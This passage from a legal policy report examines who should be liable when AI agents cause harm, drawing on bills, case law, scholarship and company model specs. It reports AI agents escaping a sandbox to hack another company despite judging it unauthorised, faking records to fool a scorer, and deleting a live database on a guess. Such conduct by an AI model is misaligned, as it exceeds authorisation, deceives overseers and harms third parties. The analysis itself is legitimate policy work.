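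The senators supporting liability argue that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Murphy went further and said executives could face prison. Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports, so the bill's bipartisan sponsorship does not mean it is likely to pass.

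### What insurers will cover

Weil wants to require developers to carry liability insurance, because a right to compensation is worth little if the developer cannot pay. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for poor ones.

Insurers have been cautious about taking on this role. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A few firms have instead begun to cover AI risks. Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover in 2025 for legal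 claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

A developer can fix a fault for every user at once because they share a model, but sharing a model also makes the fault hard to insure. House fires mostly happen independently, so an insurer with 100,000 houses can predict its yearly losses fairly well. But if one update makes a popular model too likely to delete files, thousands of policyholders may claim in the same week. Insurers can handle an occasional large claim more easily than thousands of claims at once.

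Even the largest developers may not have enough insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for computing power worth a third of that amount after a single incident in which nobody reported lasting damage to customers.

### Objections to holding developers liable

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every way customers will use it. Anthropic could not have known that a car-rental software company kept a powerful token in an unrelated file. This is a good reason not to make the developer pay for everything its model does, but it is a weaker defence when the fault is a general tendency. Anthropic didn't need to know anything about car rental to test whether its model guesses before deleting things. A kitchen knife manufacturer is in a different position,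 because the user decides what the knife cuts.

The objection is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Most of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on one such model, Kimi K2.5. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies or force an update on them. The argument that the developer can fix a fault for every user at once therefore doesn't work for these models, although the developer still chose the original training. A liability rule that ignored this difference might stop developers from releasing open-weight models. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency.

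Critics also say that liability will slow useful work. Reason magazine argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Hawley's office promises accountability "without stifling innovation", but a liability rule can't make anybody safer without changing what developers do, and it is meant to slow some work. If a product is profitable only because strangers bear the losses from its accidents, society may be better off without it.

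A better version of the objection is that developers might abandon projects that do more good than harm if they had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit. Users and the wider public keep much of the value that models create. This is a serious argument for limiting damages or subsidising valuable research, but it is less persuasive as a reason to leave Hugging Face to cover the cost of an OpenAI experiment.

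The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the kind of safety evaluation that led to the attack until it showed that it could run such evaluations responsibly. But developers need these evaluations to choose their safeguards, and a developer that feared liability for testing might test less and release models it understood less well. Liability for deployment would discourage that, but only if the penalty for releasing an untested model were at least as severe as the penalty for a careless test.

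Strict rules may also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, better test facilities and their own compensation funds. A start-up might be required to buy insurance and find no insurer willing to sell it. But a start-up with few assets also has less to fear from a large judgment, since it can go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid. Exempting small developers would therefore leave the public exposed to the companies least able to compensate it. Requiring insurance in proportion to a model's dangers would be better than exempting developers by size, if insurers were willing to provide it.

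On this view, Anthropic is responsible in the PocketOS case for a model that took an irreversible step on a guess, but someone suing Anthropic would still have to show that safer training was available and would have prevented the deletion. The case against OpenAI over Hugging Face is much stronger, because OpenAI trained the models, knew they could hack and was the only company that could have stopped them. But much of the evidence concerns how OpenAI ran the test, and it would be equally strong against a company that had run the same test on another developer's model.

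## The view that the deployer or operator should answer

People who hold the deployer or operator responsible begin with the decision to give an agent access. Somebody at the mail-order company chose to use an agent, told it to clear out the old test records, and gave it a password that also opened the live orders. The developer had no say in any of those choices.

The company was also better placed to know what it could lose. Its staff could find out in an afternoon that one table holds orders customers have already paid for, and that the only backup is stored next to it. A developer can measure how often its model deletes things on a guess, but it can't know either of those facts.

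Withholding a permission is usually easy and doesn't require understanding the model. A programmer who has no idea what the agent might do with live orders can still give it a password that opens only the test database. The company also gains from the agent's work, and its customers dealt with it directly. A customer whose order has vanished knows to complain to the company, and may never have heard of the AI company.

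### The cheapest precaution

Calabresi's argument about the cheapest cost avoider (often called the least-cost avoider by lawyers) can favour either side. In the earlier example, ten deletions a year across 100,000 companies cost $50,000 each, and the developer could have prevented them with $400,000 of better training. Suppose all ten deletions happen among 2,000 companies that let the agent write to live data and keep no separate backup. If each spends $50 on an engineer's time to narrow the agent's access, they prevent the same $500,000 of damage for $100,000.

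Deletions at each of those 2,000 companies cause an expected loss of $250 a year, so a company that bore the whole loss would spend the $50. But if $220 of the $250 falls on its customers, the company saves only $30 by spending $50, and it will probably leave the access as it is. Requiring it to compensate its customers would give it a reason to spend the money.

This result holds only if the companies know which of them are at risk. If every company had to pay an engineer $50 to find out, the total would be $5 million, ten times the cost of the deletions. Better training becomes the cheaper precaution once more than 8,000 companies have to check. A company normally knows whether it has given an agent the password to live data, which supports holding the operator responsible. But PocketOS did not know what its token could do.

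### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Incomplete instructions are an old legal problem because people have long relied on others to act for them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the legal rules with what computer scientists call under-specification. Agency law applies when one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control.

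An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has indicated. This includes implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the carrier if the principal hasn't named one. Riedl and Desai add a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m. An agent who pays a private courier $95 when the postal service charges $75 has probably acted within that authority if the postal service has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and may have to pay the extra $50.

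Apparent authority protects the people an agent deals with. If a company gives someone the title and business card of a vice-president of operations, a supplier can hold the company to a large contract that this person signs, even if the company never authorized it. The company controls the title and the card, so it bears the risk that they mislead someone.

Principals therefore don't have to list everything an agent must not do. A court can ask what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood. A temporary worker told to clear out old test records has implied authority to decide which test records are old, but not to delete customers' orders. Riedl and Desai regard value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, as computer science's way of filling the same gap.

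The comparison fails in several places. Human agents know they can be sued or prosecuted, so the temporary worker has a reason to ask before deleting anything doubtful. Software has no such reason, and it has no money of its own. In the courier example, the agent owes the principal $50, but when a software agent overspends, the principal bears the loss unless a vendor or developer has agreed to cover it or a bank reverses the payment.

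A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, whereas an AI agent may be following someone else's instructions as well. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it for $450 from another seller, because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. The agent met the shopper's clear goal, yet the shopper paid $25 more because of an instruction they could not see. It would be odd to hold an operator fully responsible for an agent that someone else was partly directing.

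*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, goes further and argues that software cannot be a legal agent at all. It also argues that the principal is unclear, because model trainers, hosting companies, software developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. On this view, a business that uses AI agents to represent its clients is itself the legal agent and must take full responsibility for what the software does. This supports holding deployers responsible much more than it supports blaming the client who typed the instruction.

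Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about accidents. They write mainly about online shopping, where sellers check who is buying and banks can reverse a payment. Reversing a payment doesn't help when an agent has deleted data. Riedl and Desai also expect alignment training to make it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless goal will carry out an obviously harmful plan, but the incidents of 2026 make that expectation look premature.

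### When an employer pays for an employee's wrong

An employer's vicarious liability, which American lawyers call *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), generally covers only wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job. The employer pays if a delivery driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, but usually not if the driver has taken the van on holiday. An act that breaks the employer's rules can still be part of the job, since a driver who speeds to finish the round is still delivering parcels.

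Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable in this way, because the contractor decides how to do the work. An AI agent is somewhat like a contractor because it chooses its own steps. But it is more like an employee, because it works with its operator's passwords, often under its operator's name, and has no business of its own that could pay damages.

LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable under this rule only if the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong. Software that has no legal duties cannot breach one, so its operator may not be liable under it. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), Weil wrote after the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken in, but that American law treats an AI agent's break-in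 very differently.

Many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew. AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a company that replaced its staff with software might escape those rules. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Courts would then judge the people behind the program by an objective standard, which asks how a reasonable person would have behaved, regardless of what the defendant was thinking.

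Under their proposal, nobody could lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. If a human adviser would owe clients the highest standard of care, a company that gives the adviser's job to a program would still owe it. Where the law would require proof that a human acted recklessly or knowingly, it would be enough to show that the people who designed, maintained or used the program acted unreasonably.

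Ayres and Balkin argue that lenient standards exist to protect human freedom. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. Without that protection, fear of lawsuits might keep people from saying useful things. A program has no political liberty to lose and cannot be frightened into silence. The argument is persuasive about the program, but the operator is a person, and a harsh standard could discourage operators from useful work too. Ayres and Balkin partly avoid this problem by asking only for reasonable care in most cases.

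Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make it much harder to hold operators liable than Ayres and Balkin's standard would, because the bill requires knowing recklessness. An operator who carelessly gave an agent the wrong password, without thinking about hacking, would not be liable under the bill but could be under Ayres and Balkin's standard.

Ayres and Balkin would also make designers liable for careless training and foreseeable misuse. In their example, a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. The designer must take reasonable steps to prevent this, and a user must take reasonable steps to check the claims before publishing them. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a similar approach and propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They argue that attributing its conduct to people or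 companies achieves the aims of AI personhood proposals without making the system a legal person.

### A decided case about a chatbot

Courts have rarely had to apply any of this to an AI system's mistakes, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about 1,630 Canadian dollars. Air Canada then refused him a refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

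Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

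Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statements accurate. He did not enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract. The airline had given him no evidence about how the chatbot worked. An operator that does not describe its precautions may therefore find it hard to show that it was careful.

The Air Canada case is a limited precedent for agents. The chatbot made a statement but took no action, and the airline lost partly because it failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. The law firm Jones Walker points out that the decision does not bind American courts and arose from a straightforward consumer dispute. The dispute was also between a business and its own customer, whereas a stranger harmed by an agent would first have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care.

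### Vague goals as a way to cheat

Operators often defend themselves by saying that they never asked for the harmful act. This defence is weaker if people choose vague goals because they want results they would be embarrassed to request. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran a series of experiments to test whether people do this, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

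In the basic task, a participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. A reported 1 paid one cent, a 2 paid two cents, and so on up to six cents. Accurate reports would earn 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do so. The researchers varied how participants instructed the program.

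| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported the ten rolls in person | About 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

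A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method was offered, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to state the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work it out.

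The figure for the dial probably overstates the dishonesty somewhat. The dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the scoring doesn't account for the effect.

The results were less dramatic when people wrote instructions in sentences, which is how most people instruct AI agents. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate for people who wrote rules. They did not ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the human. In a fourth study, participants earned money and then declared it for tax, with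 35 percent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income than humans (82.9 percent compared with 85.0 percent).

The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The result still shows that an operator who replaces a person with a program can lose the chance that the person might have refused.

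The experiments matter most for responsibility when the operator profits from a method it left unmentioned. A company resembles the participants who turned the dial if it tells an agent to reduce churn, enjoys the lower cancellation rate and never asks how the agent achieved it. Its vague goal is then a reason to blame it more. But the experiments show only that some people use vagueness this way, not that any particular operator did. Most operators are vague because they are in a hurry or have not imagined the harmful method, and an operator whose agent deletes the operator's own database has gained nothing from leaving deletion unmentioned.

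### The moral crumple zone

Holding the operator responsible can also mean blaming whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, a human with little control can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet other people had designed the control room,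 and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging problem that set off the accident but kept the reactor running.

Elish sees the same pattern in the treatment of the pilots of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. In a more recent example, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver's job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. VentureBeat's *When AI hurts people, who is held responsible?* reports that a grand jury later charged the driver with negligent homicide. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

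AI agents put people in similar positions. Nobody watching PocketOS's agent could have intervened in a deletion that took nine seconds, and Amazon attributed the Kiro interruption to user error, which puts the blame on the engineers nearest the tool. Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators worldwide have instinctively turned to human overseers to control the risks of AI. *Humans Outside the Loop* instead proposes shifting liability from the humans who work with an AI system to those who made the choices behind it. It also warns that contracts limiting liability can distance the makers of AI products from the harm they cause.

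Defenders of the operator view can accept much of this by distinguishing the programmer who typed the instruction from the company that employs them. Under vicarious liability, the company already has to pay damages, which it can afford, and it can change how its staff grant access. Elish also wants attention to move to the managers who set the conditions in which operators worked. For an AI agent, many of those managers work for the deployer.

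They can also point out that the control-room staff did not choose their instruments, whereas a company chooses which passwords to give an agent. A company that cannot control each step of an agent's run may still have had complete control over what the agent could access. This reply works well for a bank with a security department but less well for a hobbyist or a three-person firm, where one person is both manager and operator and has probably accepted whatever access the vendor's tool requested.

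### Users who cannot judge a system's errors

Selbst (2020) raises a different difficulty in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*. Under negligence, a defendant is liable only if more care would have prevented the harm. Selbst considers tools that advise people, such as software that recommends a treatment to a doctor. The software is useful because it finds patterns no doctor could see, which is also why the doctor often can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one. If no amount of care would have exposed the error, the doctor was not negligent. AI might then reduce the number of injuries while leaving the remaining victims with nobody to sue.

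Selbst thinks users should keep their duty of care, and he objects to rules that would let professionals shed it by buying "a fancier computer" and leaving the manufacturer liable. He concludes that negligence law will need support, at least from legislation that requires AI systems to be transparent and interpretable. He doubts that courts can adapt to AI as they did to earlier technologies, because companies keep their systems secret and the systems change quickly.

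Selbst's argument applies less strongly to agents than to advisory tools. A doctor using an advisory tool has to judge the quality of each recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. A company can protect its database without predicting any particular error, by keeping the agent away from live data and storing a backup elsewhere. If it skips these precautions and the agent damages the data, a court could find negligence, because more care would have prevented the harm. This reasoning fails when the task requires the dangerous permission. An agent that pays invoices has to be able to spend money, and a person who reviews each payment has to judge the agent's decisions one by one, as the doctor does.

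Other scholars would change what a court asks. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would call an algorithm negligent if it caused injuries more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work. If clerks and agents together caused one harmful deletion in 10,000 clean-up jobs, an agent that caused two in 10,000 would fail the test, and nobody would have to explain either deletion. But the standard needs injury rates, which nobody has published for agents. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a new or obscure chain of causes should not excuse a defendant, though it mainly targets developers. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, is more confident than Selbst that existing doctrines are flexible enough, since they have coped with new technologies before.

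### PocketOS and Hugging Face

On this view, PocketOS bears much of the responsibility for the loss of its database. It would have been easy to keep the token away from the agent and store a separate backup, and the company knew how much its customers relied on the data. Under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, a court would ask whether a reasonable software company would have checked what the token could do, so it doesn't matter that Crane never imagined the deletion.

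Apparent authority suggests another point against PocketOS. Railway received a deletion request with a valid token, much as a supplier might receive an order from someone with a vice-president's business card. PocketOS had created the token and was responsible for where it was stored. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Railway designed both the token and the unclear process for creating it, while the supplier had no part in making the card. That unclear process put Crane in a position similar to that of the staff at Three Mile Island, who had no direct reading of what they most needed to know.

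The rental firms could seek compensation from PocketOS under their contracts with it, subject to any limits in those contracts. The travellers who arrived to find no booking had contracts only with the rental firms. They would struggle to sue PocketOS for negligence, because American courts rarely let people recover purely financial losses from a company they have no contract with. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should extend negligence to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. A mistaken deletion might not be close enough to such wrongdoing to qualify.

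In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. As operator, it removed safeguards and resumed the tests after the July outage. OpenAI would have paid for prevention in either role, so there is no need to work out whether the operator or the developer could have prevented the attack more cheaply.

The comparison with an employee also favours holding OpenAI responsible. The agents broke their instructions to carry out the task OpenAI had set them, like the driver who speeds to finish the round. An American court might still decide that software cannot commit the underlying wrong. Hugging Face is unlikely to bring the case that would settle this. eNCA reports that Delangue said on July 31 that his company would not take legal action for the time being.

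Selbst's objection does little to excuse OpenAI. A doctor may be unable to judge a diagnostic program, but OpenAI had built the models and was running the test to find out how dangerous they were. Elish's warning applies to some of OpenAI's employees. The on-call staff who advised on June 27 that the run did not have to stop were close to the agents and are easy to blame, but they may not have been the ones who decided to run these tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning.

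## The view that responsibility should be divided by role

OpenAI held every role in the Hugging Face attack, but different parties usually train an agent, deploy it and set its task, and none of them can do the others' work. In the mail-order example, only the AI company can train the model to inspect records before deleting them. The IT department decides which database the password opens and where the backup is stored, and the programmer knows which records are old test records. People who would divide responsibility by role argue that each party should have the duty it can perform, and should answer for the harm if it fails to perform it.

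Calabresi's search for the cheapest cost avoider tends to pick one party. This works well when one precaution makes the others unnecessary, but often several are worth taking. Suppose a bad deletion would cost $100,000 and has a 4 percent chance of happening in any year. Better training would cost the developer $500 per customer, and narrower access would cost the deployer $300. Either precaution would halve the chance of a bad deletion.

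| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Better training only | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Narrower access only | $300 | $2,000 | $2,300 |
| Both | $800 | $1,000 | $1,800 |

If either the developer or the deployer had to pay for every deletion, the other would have no reason to pay for its own precaution, which costs the developer $500 and the deployer $300. Both will take care if each is liable for deletions that happen when it has neglected its own precaution. Whoever suffers the remaining deletions then bears the loss of $1,000 a year, because neither party has neglected its precaution.

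### Gaps in contracts and gaps in goals

Somebody has to decide each party's duty, including in situations nobody has thought of. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with an old problem in economics and law. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state what each side must do in every possible circumstance. A seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

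Contracts have gaps because people can't think of everything, drafting costs money, and courts can't check some terms. AI objectives have gaps for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard a misspecified reward as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Two companies may also leave a term open deliberately because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate. Similarly, an operator may type a short instruction and plan to correct the agent as it works, but this works only if the agent stops to be corrected.

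Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk around the vase. The worker knows that courts and customs add implied terms to the contract, and expects to pay for the vase, lose the job, or at least feel ashamed if it breaks.

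For an AI system to fill gaps in the same way, it would have to predict which actions a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a reason not to take them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't propose writing a fixed list of values into the machine. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but it may not be if the patients believe the vase is sacred.

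Current language models are much better than the robot was at predicting implied terms. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that it was probably unauthorised and then joined in, so they had identified the implied term but did not act on it. The developer is mainly responsible for correcting that failure through training. The deployer has to supply the local terms that no model could infer, such as which of its tables holds paid orders.

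Someone also needs the authority to decide what a contract leaves open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a finding from the economics of ownership that an asset produces the most when it belongs to the party whose decisions on matters the contract doesn't cover most affect its value. A similar rule for agents would assign each decision the contract doesn't cover, and responsibility for it, to the party with the most influence over its outcome. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether machines will need special legal institutions to settle ambiguities. Meanwhile, companies and governments have begun writing some of the missing terms.

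### Who must do what

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, was an early attempt to divide responsibility by role, published by OpenAI in December 2023. It distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer and the user, who corresponds to the operator in this report. It proposes seven practices: testing whether an agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, giving it cautious defaults, making its activity readable, monitoring it automatically, making it traceable to a person, and keeping the ability to switch it off.

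Some practices clearly belong to one party, such as training a model to prefer the least disruptive way of doing a task, which only the developer can do. Others could belong to several parties, and Shavit and colleagues often leave the choice open. They suggest that a doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more of the responsibility than a member of the public using a diagnostic app. In the app's case, more might fall on the company behind it. They describe their list of practices as a basis for discussion and make no strong recommendation about who should be accountable.

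OpenAI has since written much of the developer's role into its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean the businesses that build on its models, most of which would usually be called deployers.

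In its October version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) required an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope sets a time limit and covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval. The agent may not go beyond the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Within the scope, it should prefer reversible actions and back things up before taking irreversible ones. For instance, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, a compliant agent offers to archive them instead.

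OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it wrote that it wants models to use good judgment in "situations their instructions don’t explicitly address", which is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The new version prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. The rule about controlling side effects, which nobody could override before, is now a default that users can explicitly override. The practical difference may be small, since users could already authorise risky actions. But an operator who explicitly overrides that default has a weaker complaint against OpenAI if the agent then deletes something.

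Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on rules. Under the constitution, Claude should take special care with destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. It should also report that it can't do a task as specified rather than get around a safeguard. Businesses that build on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so take on responsibility for Claude's appropriate use on their platforms. The constitution calls these businesses "operators", but they are deployers as this report uses the term.

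Both companies wrote these documents themselves, and neither document gives an injured stranger a right to compensation. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes. A court could still treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful developer would do, but it would have to be cautious, or developers would learn to publish undemanding standards.

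The heaviest legal duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. The provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage the system's risks, document it, write instructions for use, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

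EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the duties for high-risk AI from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2, 2025. They must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand those models, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk, so neither the company that sold it nor the company that used it would have the high-risk duties.

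Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, name the people accountable for it, decide which actions need human approval, and train the staff who use it. It also recommends that they settle responsibilities with their suppliers by contract.

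| Text | Developer or vendor | Deployer | Operator | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 practices | Train cautious defaults | Limit, monitor and be able to stop the agent | Check that the agent suits the task and approve costly actions | None |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Set boundaries and train models to control side effects | Direct the application within those boundaries | Direct the work and approve any wider scope | Company policy |
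| Anthropic's constitution | Train Claude to pause before destructive actions | Accept usage policies and ensure appropriate use | Few stated duties | Company policy |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, document the system and design for oversight | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and keep logs | No separate duties | Binding, mostly from December 2027 |
| Singapore's framework | Agree responsibilities by contract | Limit access, name accountable people and set approval points | Learn the agent's limits and oversee its work | None |

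The allocations mostly agree on what developers and deployers should do. They cover the operator's duties in much less detail, although the operator writes the goal. None requires the person writing an instruction to mention what the agent must leave alone.

### A bill that leaves misread instructions open

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill, which is separate from Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, concerns agents that shop, book travel and manage accounts for consumers. It would require large online platforms to give these agents access. In return, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, according to *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the proposal from Warner's office. A duty of loyalty doesn't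 settle who pays when an agent misreads an instruction.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, agents, and in effect the companies that provide them, would have to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, keep auditable records, and use the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these duties. The Commission could remove a provider from the registry and seek civil penalties.

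The firm's example of a hard case is a request to "book a good hotel in New York". Suppose the user expects to pay about $300 a night and the agent books a room at $900. The agent followed the instruction but may not have met the user's expectations. The bill, which was before the Senate Commerce Committee in July, doesn't allocate the extra $600 a night among the user, the hotel, the booking platform and the agent's provider, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user. Existing rules on unauthorised payments are only a partial guide, because the user did authorise the agent to book something.

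### State reporting laws and the Hugging Face attack

Nobody can work out each party's share of responsibility for a harm that stays secret, so dividing responsibility depends partly on a duty to report accidents. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, concluded that the July attack would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Bailey did not go through the statutes, which support that conclusion less clearly than Bailey suggests.

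Only California's law, Senate Bill 53, was in force in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), so neither could have required a report then.

Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury
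- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three, but the last doesn't require injury. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is too broad when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

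Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends on whether its agents deceived it to get past its controls. Breaking out through a software flaw is not obviously deception. The agents faked some records, but mainly to fool the automatic scorer. Bailey is probably right about California, though a regulator could plausibly argue otherwise.

A report would not necessarily have helped the victim. Developers have 15 days to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and KQED points out that notifying that office is not the same as telling the public. Under the law, whether an incident must be reported depends mainly on how much damage it did. A rule meant to help divide responsibility would instead require developers to file a report whenever an agent reached a third party's systems without permission, and to tell the third party.

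### Many hands

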